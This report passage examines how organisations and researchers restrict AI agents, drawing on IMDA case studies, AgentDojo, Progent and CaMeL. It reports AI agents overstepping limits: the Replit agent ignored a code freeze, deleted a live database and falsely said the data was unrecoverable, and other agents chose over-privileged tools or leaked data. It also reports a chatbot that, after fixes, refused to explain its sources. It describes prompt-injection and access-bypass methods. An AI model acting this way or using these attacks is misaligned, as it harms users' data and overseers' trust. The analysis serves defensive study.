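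Like Tencent, GovTech found that approvals were a burden, so it let users choose a sandbox built into the operating system, where the assistant can run some commands without asking. Tencent reduces the number of requests by remembering old approvals, while GovTech restricts what an unapproved command can affect. GovTech's method is closer to the structural limits IMDA prefers, and it would protect the database from the altered test script as long as the database was outside the sandbox.

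GovTech also simplified its arrangements for outside tools, because developers found the original containers too complex. Where possible, it now uses the coding tools' own sandboxes and a gateway run by Cloudflare. This makes the safer option easier to use, but GovTech depends more on its vendors' engineering.

### Limits outside the agent's control

Terminal 3, the data privacy company whose payroll cap appeared in the previous section, goes furthest in taking enforcement away from the agent. Before each monthly payroll run, its human resources director issues a digital authorisation that covers only that run. It specifies the maximum bank transfer, which employees' records the agent may use, the government contribution rates, and the categories and limits for expense claims. Of the seven cases, this one most closely matches IMDA's advice that authority should be narrow and expire.

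Salaries, identity numbers and bank details stay inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the hardware sealed off from other software. The agent gets only reference codes for employees and general reasons why an item needs attention. Every action passes through the sealed environment, which blocks any unauthorised action and records the attempt in a tamper-proof log.

According to IMDA, this design eliminates the risk that someone will extract sensitive data from the agent. That is plausible for data the agent never receives. However, the hardware can't verify that a payment is deserved, so an employee's claim for a dinner that never took place will pass every check if the amount is under the limit.

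Payroll also suits this treatment unusually well because the company knows before each run whom it has to pay and roughly how much. A business that handles complaints can't list next month's customers, so it would have to authorise the agent by rule instead of by customer name.

Many business programs now come with their own agents, which MSD doesn't control. By default, MSD confines each vendor's agent to that vendor's platform, so the agent in a personnel system could not change records in another vendor's finance system. The vendor has presumably tested its agent on its own platform, but may never have tested what happens when the agent acts on another company's software.

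Confining an agent to one platform offers less protection when the platform is large. An office suite may hold a company's email, files and calendar, so an agent confined to it could still leak a confidential document without leaving the platform. A deployer that adopts MSD's rule should also limit what the agent can do within the platform.

### A company that gave its agents wide access

Stability Solutions, which builds blockchain infrastructure, took almost the opposite approach and designed its in-house system, L3, to have access to as much information as possible. L3 consists of 26 agents that run around the clock across nearly every part of the company. They write code, resolve network problems and act as personal assistants.

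Because L3 has access to data from outside engineering, it can warn engineers that an upgrade they are planning would disrupt a marketing campaign. An agent with only engineering data would not know about the campaign, and nobody drawing up a list of permissions would have thought that an upgrade required access to marketing plans. Least privilege would make L3 less useful here, because the value of its warnings comes from connections that people did not foresee.

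Stability Solutions applied tighter limits when it built Howard, an agent that answers questions from the public. Howard has its own memory, which contains only information that L3's agents have selected for it. Employees read outsiders' messages before Howard does, to remove attacks and intrusive questions. The company has written instructions about what Howard may disclose. It expects to drop the human screening as the agent improves.

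The separate memory is a strong protection, since Howard can't reveal information it doesn't have. But other agents decide what goes into that memory, and they have access to nearly everything. If one of them wrongly treats a trade secret as safe to share, the secret ends up in Howard's memory, and Howard talks to strangers. A fixed list of approved documents would be more reliable. Screening every message by hand works for a demonstration but would be expensive for an agent with thousands of users.

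The distinction between internal and external agents may also make internal agents seem safer than they are. Like the refund shop's order database, the material an internal agent reads may include text from outsiders, such as a supplier's email or a public code library. IMDA does not say how much outside text L3's internal agents read, but agents that work on software and marketing would normally need some.

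### OpenClaw

OpenClaw's default settings confine the agent even less. IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026) explains that the agent inherits the privileges of the user account that installs it. Unless the user turns on sandboxing, it can open any file the user can, including the stored passwords and tokens it uses to log in to other services. This access does not exceed the user's own permissions, but it violates least privilege.

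In a shared chat channel, OpenClaw may also take instructions from anyone present. Attackers can also get in through its add-ons, called skills. By February 2026, researchers had found more than 800 malicious skills on the public marketplace ClawHub, some disguised as video downloaders or cryptocurrency trackers. By late April, a public database listed more than 400 security vulnerabilities related to OpenClaw, including over 100 of high severity and over 10 rated critical. These figures come from outside security researchers, who have less of a stake in them than the sources of most numbers in the case studies. The figures count flaws and malicious files, so they don't show how many people were harmed.

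OpenClaw's memory lets an attacker split an attack across separate instructions. In IMDA's example, the attacker plants one instruction to gather all relevant data in one place when preparing a financial report, and another to export any such collection to an external backup. Each instruction looks harmless, so a filter that examines one message at a time could let both through. The next time the agent prepares a financial report, it follows both and sends the data out.

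If a deployer uses several narrow agents, as IMDA recommends, an attacker who takes over the calendar agent doesn't also get access to the code. Each agent needs its own credentials but should never see them. It sends requests with a placeholder, which a separate service replaces with a short-lived token, so an attacker who reads everything in the agent's memory finds nothing to log in with.

IMDA also wants the most important controls to be beyond the agent's reach, including the off-switch, the rules on outgoing connections and the logs. An agent with administrator rights on the machine that stores its log can delete the evidence of its mistakes. For the same reason, IMDA warns that an ordinary software container may not isolate the agent enough, because the container shares parts of the operating system with everything else on the machine.

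IMDA suggests testing these limits by asking the agent for a file it should not be able to open, or by telling it to "clean up the folder" and checking whether it waits for approval before deleting anything. A written policy can still fail because of an overlooked setting elsewhere in the system.

IMDA acknowledges that its recommendations make OpenClaw less useful, and describes this as an inherent trade-off between safety and helpfulness. People want OpenClaw as a personal assistant, and an assistant that can't read email or open files is not much use. IMDA lets users decide how much risk to take, but asks them to decide deliberately rather than just keep the default settings.

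Two weeks later, CSA turned the case study into an advisory with separate lists for individuals and organisations. Only the list for organisations covers what to do after an attack, which includes rebuilding the agent's environment from a clean copy and checking its memory and connected services. A restart would leave a poisoned memory in place. CSA had contributed to IMDA's document and drew the advisory from it, so the advisory adds little independent support.

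### How much the accounts prove

The case studies are good evidence that organisations can build these limits, since one detailed example is enough to show that a company can divide IT requests into tiers or cap a payroll run. Judging whether the limits prevent harm would require the number of harmful actions with the limits in place and an estimate of the number without them, and none of the seven organisations publishes either.

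The figures these organisations publish mostly concern time and money. Dayos says it took 45 days to retire its old system and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees, but it doesn't say what the new agent costs to run or how many requests it gets wrong. It is also unclear how much work the agent does. According to IMDA, it fully automates Tier 1, which makes up 60% of all requests. In June, however, Dayos (2026) claimed that the agent resolves "60% of Tier 1 tickets" autonomously. If that is right, the agent handles only 36% of all requests alone, and people deal with 40% of the supposedly easy Tier 1 cases.

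The closest comparison is between Stability Solutions, which describes very loose limits on its agents for internal use, and the other six organisations, which describe fairly tight ones. None of the seven reports a serious incident. This is probably because companies rarely volunteer their failures, so the lack of reported incidents is weak evidence both that limits make no difference and that the strict designs work.

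The way IMDA collects the cases makes this worse, because it invites organisations to submit examples of responsible deployment, ideally ones that demonstrate part of the framework. A company that abandoned its agent after a costly mistake has little reason to apply. Cyber Sierra, which built an agent to fill in security questionnaires, is a partial exception among the other case studies. It admits that early versions gave inaccurate answers because they relied on expired documents, and explains how it reorganised the documents to fix this. Tests by Google and the property company CDL also found faults, but these were controlled tests, so the next section covers them.

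Some contributors also benefit commercially. Dayos uses its inclusion to sell Hero, and its release for finance chiefs (Dayos, 2026) presents the framework as a checklist for choosing a vendor. Dayos is also an approved vendor under an IMDA programme through which qualifying customers can recover 30% to 50% of the cost of AI projects. Its account may still be accurate, but a company in this position would be unlikely to publish a high error rate.

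Outside accounts of Dayos and OCBC add little independent evidence. Rajah & Tann, which contributed to version 1.5, summarises the Dayos case without testing it. The Straits Times (2025) reported that OCBC has a central system to monitor its AI models for accuracy and invented facts, but the information came from the bank.

Limited evidence suggests that caution is common beyond the selected cases. At an event for the AI Verify Foundation, an IMDA subsidiary that promotes AI testing, a speaker from IBM said most of IBM's clients in the region were keen on agents that call tools and follow several steps, but were limiting the agents' autonomy for now. This is one vendor's impression of its own customers. It suggests OCBC's approach is more typical than Stability Solutions', but it isn't evidence that OCBC's approach is safer.

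Independent testing could provide what the case studies lack, and it was possible before IMDA collected them. By May 2025 the AI Verify Foundation and IMDA had matched 17 organisations that use AI with 16 specialist testers, in a pilot for generative AI applications. According to The Business Times, the minister Josephine Teo said in October 2026 that stronger safeguards for agents could include independently verifiable evidence that they work. A week later IMDA announced the first five companies accredited to test AI for others, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents*. IMDA thanks four of the five, AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore and Resaro, for contributing to version 1.5. These four can give a deployer an outside opinion of its agent, but they are less well placed to judge whether IMDA's advice is right.

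## What controlled tests of restricted agents show

Researchers can run the same agent on the same tasks with and without a restriction, a comparison that companies' case studies lack. These tests provide fairly strong evidence for one claim behind IMDA's advice, that structural limits are more reliable than prompt-layer ones. The evidence is weaker for a second claim, that an agent loses little usefulness when a deployer narrows its access, mainly because test tasks seldom require access that nobody planned for.

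### How AgentDojo works

Much of this research builds on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of tests that simulates four settings: an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. The agent gets an ordinary request, such as paying a bill described in a file, and the tools to carry it out. The researchers also plant an instruction in something the agent will read, telling it to do a different job for an attacker, such as sending the attacker money.

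AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks and 27 attacker goals. Debenedetti and colleagues paired each task with every goal in the same setting, which gave 629 security tests. The banking setting, for example, has 16 tasks and 9 goals, so it accounts for 144 of the tests.

They took three measurements:

- Benign utility is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes when there is no attack.
- Utility under attack is the share of security tests in which the agent completes the user's task and does nothing harmful.
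- The attack success rate is the share of security tests in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

Ordinary code checks the outcome, for instance whether money has left the account. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use a language model as the judge, because an instruction that fooled the agent might fool the judge too.

An attack can also fail because the agent isn't able to carry it out. In 2024 every model completed less than 66% of the ordinary tasks, and the more capable models tended to be easier to attack. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that AgentDojo also gives the agent each attacker's goal as an ordinary request, to distinguish agents that resist an attack from those that can't carry it out.

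### Removing tools the task does not need

Debenedetti and colleagues tested several defences on an agent built on GPT-4o. Two only changed the text the model read. One put markers around everything a tool returned and told the model to ignore instructions inside them, and the other repeated the user's request after each tool call. A third used a separate classifier to look for planted instructions and stopped the agent if it found one.

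The tool filter instead restricted which tools the agent could use. Before the agent read any outside data, the model listed the tools the task required, and the software removed the rest. If the user asked for a summary of their emails, the agent could read email but not send it.

With the filter, attacks succeeded in about 47 of 629 tests (7.5%). In a separate experiment without a defence, a planted message that used the right names for the user and the model succeeded 47.7% of the time. The filter worked well because many ordinary tasks only required the agent to read, while the attacker needed it to write.

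The filter fails when the task requires the tools the attacker wants, which was true of 17% of the tests. The online shop's refund agent has this problem because it needs its payment and email tools to do its job. The filter also fails when nobody can list the tools in advance, as when the agent has to open a file to find out what to do next. If the agent keeps its memory between tasks, a planted instruction could also tell it to wait for a task that comes with the tools the attack needs, though AgentDojo did not test this.

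Many of the defences raised the share of tasks agents completed when there was no attack, which slightly surprised the researchers. This was perhaps because the defences emphasise the user's request more. Under attack, however, every defence lost 15–20% of utility. An attacker who can't steal from the shop may therefore still be able to stop its agent from paying legitimate refunds.

### Progent: checking each tool call

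A deployer that can't take a tool away can still limit how the agent uses it. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes software that sits between an agent and its tools and checks every call against a written policy. Each rule allows or forbids a tool and can set conditions on its input. For example, a rule could let the refund agent send emails only to the address on the order. Rules that forbid an action take priority over rules that allow it, and the software blocks any call that no rule covers. When it blocks a call, it sends the agent a message explaining why, so the agent can look for another way to finish the task.

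Nobody could write a new policy by hand for every request, so a language model writes the first one from the user's request and the list of tools. It updates the policy as the agent learns more. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed:

1. The first policy lets the agent search for Alice's email and do nothing else.
2. Alice's list asks for a summary of recent emails, posted on Slack. The model proposes to add the tools for reading emails, looking up Slack details and posting. This gives the agent more access, so someone has to approve it.
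3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name. The model changes the policy so that the agent can post only to that name, and this takes effect automatically because it reduces access.
4. One of the recent emails contains an attacker's instruction to forward the whole inbox. The policy has no rule that allows the agent to send email, so the software blocks the call. The agent then posts the summary as planned.

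Progent uses a solver, a program that can prove whether a logical statement holds, to decide which changes to an agent's policy need approval. A change is a narrowing if the new policy allows no tool call that the old one blocked. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval, including a swap that stops the agent from emailing Alice but lets it email Bob. Between approvals, the agent's permissions therefore cannot grow, even if an attacker has manipulated the model that writes the policy.

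Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o both to run the agent and to write the policies. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 39.9% of tests without Progent and in 1.0% with it. On ASB, a benchmark with ten agent scenarios, Progent cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. The researchers report that the agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as they did without Progent.

ASB also provides the most direct comparison between structural and prompt-layer limits. Shi and colleagues tested three defences that only added or rearranged words in the prompt, and found them ineffective against the same attacks. On AgentDojo, the tool filter let more attacks through than Progent and reduced usefulness more because it could only keep or remove whole tools.

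The results on AgentDojo depended on how Progent handled changes to the policy:

| Treatment of policy changes | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No Progent | 39.9% |
| The first policy stays fixed | 2.5% |
| Every change takes effect, including expansions | 1.0% |
| Narrowings take effect, and software refuses every expansion | Slightly below 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

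Shi and colleagues approved every expansion of permissions automatically, to imitate a careless user, so the main result of 1.0% does not test the guarantee that permissions can only shrink. The agent's safety depended on the model writing a sensible policy and not being fooled when updating it. The result for the fixed policy is more informative for a deployer that wants something simple. The model wrote that policy before anyone could plant an instruction, and it stopped most of the attacks without any updates.

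The 0% result assumes a reviewer with strong security awareness, who would never allow payments to just anyone or add an attacker's address, and a tired clerk might do worse. The workload looks manageable, since only 6% of policy changes were expansions. If each of the shop's 100 daily refunds led to one policy change, a clerk would review about six expansions a day.

More recent models resist the attacks better on their own. Without Progent, attacks succeeded in 6.8% of tests against Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.8% against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. Progent reduced these rates to 0.5% and 0.3%. It therefore prevented fewer attacks than with GPT-4o, but still stopped more than 90% of those that would have succeeded.

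Progent can't stop an attack that uses only the permissions the task requires. A hotel could plant text in its listing that gets an agent to choose it over a better hotel, and the agent would book it with the same tool it would use for any booking. Shi and colleagues left out two AgentDojo attacks of this kind. They argue that an attacker who controls the listing could change the facts in it instead, and that even a person couldn't tell. This is a fair point, but the 1.0% still excludes a type of attack that Progent can't stop.

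The policy also has to be right. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand, and that an attacker's text could cause an automatic update to relax the rules. Progent's solver would detect the relaxation, but somebody would still have to reject it. On ASB, most of the remaining failures involved malicious tools with names and descriptions much like those of legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues reduced the failure rate to 0% with handwritten rules, but these relied on knowing which tools to trust, and a deployer may not know that.

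### CaMeL: tracking where data came from

Progent checks the input to a tool but doesn't record where that input came from. For example, a policy might let an agent email any of a company's suppliers. If an attacker replaces one supplier's address with another's in a document, the agent's call still complies with the policy, and the wrong supplier receives the email.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and others proposed in 2025, is meant to deal with this. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes how it divides the work between two language models and an interpreter, a program that carries out the plan:

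1. A privileged model reads the user's request, which CaMeL treats as trustworthy, and writes a plan. It doesn't read any untrusted data.
2. A quarantined model reads the untrusted data and extracts what the plan needs, such as an amount or an address. It has no tools.
3. The interpreter runs the plan and keeps track of the source of each piece of data. Before each tool call, it checks whether the policy lets data from that source go to that destination.

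For example, a manager might ask an agent to email Bob the total from an invoice. The plan already sets Bob as the recipient, so an instruction hidden in the invoice can't add another step. If the agent must get Bob's address from a document, the interpreter records that the address came from an untrusted source and can block confidential data from being sent there. This is a form of taint tracing done while the agent works, and it is more precise than a map drawn beforehand because the quarantined model's output can't choose the next action.

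The attacker can still corrupt the data itself. A hidden instruction in the invoice might cause the quarantined model to report a total of S$4,000 instead of S$400, and Bob would receive the wrong figure. Debenedetti and colleagues noted in 2024 that isolating an agent's parts in this way would not stop an attack that only alters the result of a tool call.

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, CaMeL prevents nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of tasks. Shi and colleagues say that CaMeL affects utility and requires developers to change the agent's internal design, whereas Progent can be added around an existing agent. They have an interest in the comparison, but their concern about utility is plausible. Writing a plan before the agent reads anything suits a request like the one about the invoice, but is harder for Alice's to-do list,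 where the agent learns what to do only by reading an email.

Both designs trust the user, which is a serious problem for the refund agent because its users are customers, and some of them may be attackers. If a customer asks for S$5,000, a model that treats the request as honest could write a policy that permits it. Progent partly addresses this with "generic policies", fixed rules that the policy written for a particular request can't override. The shop's limits on amounts and recipients would belong among these rules. The benchmark results are little evidence of how well such rules would work against a dishonest customer, because every user in the tests was honest.

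### Agents with more access than they need

Giving agents too many tools would matter less if they reliably chose the least powerful one for the job. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested this with ToolPrivBench, a benchmark covering eight domains. In every scenario, the agent has one tool that is sufficient and another with more privileges than the task requires. The refund agent would face a similar choice if it could either look up one order or query the entire customer database.

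Mainstream models often chose the more powerful tool. They chose it even more often after the weaker tool had temporarily failed, when they could have tried again. General safety training didn't reliably prevent this, and prompt instructions had only a limited effect after a failure. Training the models specifically to prefer the weaker tool substantially reduced the problem.

*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) used the benchmark's 544 scenarios to test a simpler remedy on eight models. Each model ran under five conditions: no guidance, an instruction to use the least privilege, labels showing each tool's privilege level, both the instruction and the labels, and irrelevant labels in the same format. The irrelevant labels tested whether any extra text would have the same effect.

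The labels showing privilege reduced the choice of over-privileged tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, halving the rate, while the irrelevant labels didn't help. With both the privilege labels and the instruction, the best configuration completed 51.1% of scenarios without using a risky tool, up from 18.8% with no guidance.

That is a large improvement from a few words of text, but in almost half the scenarios the agent still used a risky tool or failed to complete the task. An agent can't choose a tool that the deployer has removed. Removing the risky tools would also have had little downside here, since the benchmark guarantees that the weaker tool is sufficient. In a real business, the deployer has to judge whether a weaker tool is sufficient, and may be wrong.

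Agents show a similar lack of restraint with data. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea. The institutes gave three agents 12 routine tasks, including handling refunds, welcoming new employees and booking flights, with no attackers involved. They left irrelevant and sensitive material in the files and databases to see what the agents would do with it.

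None of the three agents was both fully correct and fully safe across all the tasks. Agents that completed a task often read information they didn't need or sent it to the wrong people. Baek and colleagues scored correctness and safety separately, because an agent that fails to send an email can't leak anything in it. When an agent didn't get far enough to face a risk, they marked the related safety criterion as not applicable rather than passed.

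The institutes did not repeat the tasks with narrower access, so their test doesn't measure how many leaks a restriction would have prevented. But the test weakens the argument that a good model can safely be given access to a whole database because it will use only what it needs.

### Computer-use agents in the Google sandbox

Computer-use agents are harder to restrict than the agents in these benchmarks. Progent's rules apply to named tools with text inputs, and Shi and colleagues say it doesn't yet cover agents that click on a screen. A rule about refunds is of little use if the software enforcing it receives only the position of a click.

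Google, CSA, GovTech and IMDA tested agents of this kind for about four months from August 2025. CSA's *AI Agents* (2026) describes three uses: checking government websites for faults, testing the safety of chatbots, and helping people apply for social assistance. The agents did much of the work well. They found inactive pages and filler text that the testers had put on websites, and guided applicants through complicated forms.

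To see how the agents handled personal data, the testers gave the social assistance agent details that the application didn't need. In a significant number of cases, the agent put them in the form anyway. IMDA reports that, according to the agent's recorded reasoning, it sometimes considered the details relevant and sometimes assumed it had to include everything it was given. Fintech News Singapore's *Singapore AI Agents Sandbox Reveals Efficiency Gains but Also Significant Risks* adds that the agent occasionally asked a person to confirm first.

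IMDA suggests that these findings could help developers write more specific instructions for the agent, but ToolPrivBench gives some reason to doubt that instructions would be enough. Giving the agent only the details that the form requires would be safer, because it would have nothing else to include. But the agent works from screenshots, which can capture financial details or identity numbers that happen to be on screen. A deployer would have to control what the screen shows as well as which files the agent can open.

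The testers also planted instructions in web content. In the chatbot tests, the agent sometimes went to arbitrary web addresses after a malicious chatbot told it to. The social assistance agent occasionally did the same when it mistook text on a page for an instruction. IMDA mentions a list of permitted websites and better prompts as possible remedies. A list that the browser enforced would be more reliable than better prompts, but it would suit an agent that fills in forms on one government website much better than one that has to search the web.

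IMDA's account gives no rates for either failure, and the testers did not report a comparison with a restricted agent. The sandbox therefore shows that these failures occur in realistic use, but not how much a particular limit would reduce them.

It also describes a restriction that kept an agent from doing its job. Early in the chatbot tests, the model's standard content filters, which were reasonable for most users, blocked the harmful prompts that the agent was supposed to enter, and testing stopped.

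### CDL's data boundaries

City Developments Limited (CDL), a Singapore property company, has a chatbot called CityInsights that answers managers' questions about its business. Each manager may see only certain kinds of data. A case study, also titled *CityInsights*, in the AI Verify Foundation's *Case Study Compendium* (2026) describes how Knovel Engineering, an AI consultancy, tested whether the system enforced those limits.

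CDL's design seems to build access limits into the system's structure. A supervisor agent checks the user's role and works out which domain the question concerns. If the user has access to that domain, the supervisor passes the question to a specialist agent, which retrieves the data. If not, the system is supposed to block the request before retrieving anything.

Knovel tested seven accounts with different permissions across four domains: property, finance, commercial and hospitality. For example, a tester logged in as someone with access only to property data and tried to find out a hotel's quarterly revenue. Knovel compared the answers with those given to authorised accounts to see whether restricted data had leaked.

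The system consistently blocked direct requests, and it refused an indirect one at the start of a new conversation. But it answered the same indirect request when testers asked several legitimate questions first. Neither the long conversation nor the indirect wording was enough on its own. In some cases, testers gave a partly wrong figure and the system revealed the restricted data by correcting it.

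A likely explanation is that the access check depended on how an agent interpreted the question. If the supervisor took a question about hotel revenue to be part of a conversation about property, it could apply the wrong permission. A database that released hotel data only to authorised logins would have refused the request regardless of the conversation. A deployer that wants to know whether a limit is structural should therefore find out which component makes the decision, since a system whose diagram shows an access check may still leave the decision to a language model.

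CDL changed the system, and Knovel's second round of tests confirmed that the bypass no longer worked. But the changes also made the chatbot refuse to explain which databases it had used and how it reached an answer. It could do this before, but now treated such requests as out of scope. Managers could still access the data, but they had lost a way of checking the answers. A test that measured only leaks would not have detected this.

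Knovel spent about 240 hours on the work, including the second round, and CDL's staff spent about 50 hours preparing. The tests covered roughly 1,000 interactions. The case study does not give the number that leaked data, so readers can't use it to estimate how often a manager would get past the limits by accident.

### From the benchmark to a business

A 1% success rate offers less protection when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt on the refund agent had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, since an attack that fails once may fail every time, but an attacker can also learn from failures and change the wording. Shi and colleagues tried three attacks designed to get around Progent, including one that used an automated search. These attacks raised the success rate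 only marginally, though determined attackers might find more effective ones.

The attack success rate also counts an attack that steals S$40 the same as one that empties an account of S$200,000. The shop's daily limit of S$6,000 would prevent most of that larger loss, but the rate would not change if the attacker still got some money. None of these tests measures whether a deployer could reverse what the agent did, or how much that would cost.

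The tasks are also simpler than much office work. In AgentDojo, the user usually states the task, and the agent should ignore the attacker's instruction. At work, much of what an agent should do comes from other people's emails and documents, as with Alice's to-do list. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, which includes helpful instructions from third parties and longer tasks that require replanning along the way. Strict limits are likely to reduce usefulness more in tests like these, because blocking every outside instruction would also block the helpful ones.

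Most of Progent's results also come from an older model, a version of GPT-4o released in August 2024. The much lower attack success rates for Claude Sonnet 4 show how quickly the baseline can change. A newer model may resist AgentDojo's attacks partly because its developers have known about them for years, so it may be less resistant to new ones.

A deployer can avoid some of these problems by testing its own agent. The shop could copy its order and payment systems, run the same requests with broad and with narrow permissions, and count both the attacks that succeed and the legitimate refunds the agent fails to pay. IMDA recommends realistic test environments and repeated runs, since an agent may respond differently to the same input. But even if a few hundred attacks failed, the shop would learn very little about attacks its testers hadn't thought of.

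## What field data, surveys and incidents show

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) provides some data on how much freedom people give agents in ordinary work. Controlled tests can't show this because they use invented tasks. Anthropic makes the Claude models and a coding agent, Claude Code.

The study uses two datasets. One consists of Claude Code sessions, which Anthropic can follow from start to finish but which overwhelmingly involve software. The other is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through Anthropic's API, the interface that lets other companies use its models. This sample covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic could not link the calls into sessions. For privacy reasons, its researchers could not read the underlying data, so they had Claude classify it.

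### Approvals and experience

Claude Code's default settings require the user to approve each action, but users can turn on automatic approval for all actions. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%.

More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that people continue to oversee the agent as they gain experience, but shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in.

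That is plausible, but the most experienced users may not be typical. The approval data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out had averaged about five a day. People who found the agent unreliable had probably stopped using it long before that, so part of the increase may reflect who kept using the product. Anthropic adds that some users may have changed a default they never liked, and that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

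Watching an agent also works better when its actions are slow enough to interrupt. A user can stop an agent that is slowly rewriting the wrong file, but not a payment that takes a fraction of a second. Software is unusually easy to supervise in this way because developers can test it before release. Anthropic expects the shift away from approvals to be slower, or to take another form, in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

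Claude Code sometimes stops by itself. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Requests for missing credentials or access made up 12% of its reasons for stopping, and requests for approval or confirmation another 11%. An agent without a password can't continue until someone supplies it, but an agent asks for confirmation only if the model recognises that it should. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not stop at the right moments.

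Most turns were short, with a median of about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% lasted at least about 25 minutes in October 2025 and more than 45 minutes in January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. Anthropic argues that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% chance of completing a task that would take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic warns that the figures are not directly comparable, since METR measures how long a person would need and Anthropic measures how long the agent ran. A 50% success rate is also too low for a deployer to let an agent pay refunds unsupervised.

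### Safeguards and irreversible actions

In the API sample, 80% of tool calls appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones.

These figures probably overstate supervision. Anthropic checked a selection by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it classified a case as having no human involvement, but it sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. There may also be errors in the other direction, because Claude had no data on safeguards that customers had built elsewhere in their systems. The 80% figure combines restricted permissions with approvals, so it doesn't show how many agents had structural limits. The study therefore provides much more information about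 agents' autonomy than about their access.

Only 0.8% of the actions, or about 8,000 calls, appeared to be irreversible. A deployer should not apply this figure to its own agent, because nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where an agent may read and edit files many times before it does anything lasting. Suppose the shop's refund agent makes eight calls to look up the order and check the policy, then pays the customer and sends an email. Two of its ten calls are irreversible, which is 25 times the average share.

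Claude also had limited context for judging each action. On its risk scale of 1 to 10, the group of actions involving automated cryptocurrency trading averaged only 2.2, although a bad trade can lose money permanently. Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real. It uses the scores to compare actions and doesn't claim that they are precise.

Anthropic uses its findings to argue against requiring a person to approve every action, which it says would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. It has a commercial interest in this argument, because approvals slow down the product it sells. But the ministry's position is much narrower than that requirement, since it wants people to review only high-stakes or irreversible actions. If roughly 0.8% of calls are irreversible, a rule covering them would hold up 8 calls in every 1,000 for the average agent. It would hold up 200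 in every 1,000 for the refund agent, so the shop needs to let payments below a set amount go through without approval.

### Other studies and missing inventories

A later Anthropic study covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people, from October 2025 to April 2026. It extends the period but still concerns one company's coding agent. Anthropic also cites outside evidence from 2025. Pan and colleagues surveyed practitioners and found that agents in live use tend to be simple and supervised by people, which fits the caution in most of the published deployments. Sarkar found that experienced developers are more likely to accept code written by an agent, which fits the rise in automatic approvals. Neither finding shows which systems the agents could reach.

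A survey of agents' permissions would depend on respondents knowing which agents they have and what those agents can do. Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state at MDDI, said in October 2026 that employees may start using AI tools on their own initiative, as the journalist Tan reported. A manager filling in a survey would leave those tools out. Those tools may also have the least carefully chosen permissions, since nobody assessed them.

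Singapore's government has not published a count for its own agencies. When a member of Parliament asked in August how many had deployed generative AI systems, MDDI (2026) answered that almost 70% of public officers regularly use AI tools, but gave no number of agencies or systems. The ministry said agencies use AI in so many ways, from common platforms to parts of larger services, that a simple count would not meaningfully measure progress. That is fair for progress, but measuring risk requires knowing how many AI agents there are and what each can do. The 70% figure does not show this, because it includes officers who only use AI to draft text or analyse information.

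### The Replit deletion

A single incident can show how a limit fails more clearly than usage data can. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He described what he wanted in ordinary language and the agent wrote the code. After nine days and more than 100 hours of work, the agent deleted the app's live database. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

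Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning that nobody, including the agent, should change anything. SaaStr says he gave the agent eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent still ran destructive commands after some database queries came back empty. Fortune (2025) reported that when asked why, the agent replied that it had panicked and had broken an instruction not to proceed without approval. The model generated this explanation afterwards, so it is weak evidence of the cause.

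The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. He recovered it himself, but SaaStr says the false answer nearly prevented him from doing so. Whether a deployer can reverse an action depends partly on whether anyone knows how. A deployer should learn how from the vendor's documentation and a trial run before it loses anything.

The agent could delete the live records because Replit used one database for both development and the live app, which SaaStr had not realized. The write access the agent needed to build the app therefore also covered the real data. SaaStr could have discovered this by adding a fake record during development and checking whether it appeared in the live app.

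Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. Within 72 hours he announced several changes, including separate databases, better tools for restoring data, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. IMDA published its framework six months later, but its advice can be applied to the case:

| Measure | Likely effect on the deletion |
|---|---|
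| Telling the agent to change nothing | None; Lemkin did this and it failed |
| Giving the agent a separate database and no access to live data | Prevents it |
| Making the agent's access read-only during the freeze | Prevents it |
| Having software hold destructive commands for approval | Prevents it if the person reads the request and refuses |
| Using a planning-only mode | Prevents it as long as the user stays in that mode |
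| Keeping backups and practising a restore | Doesn't prevent it, but limits the loss |
| Logging actions and having an off-switch | Doesn't prevent it, because one command can finish before anyone reacts |

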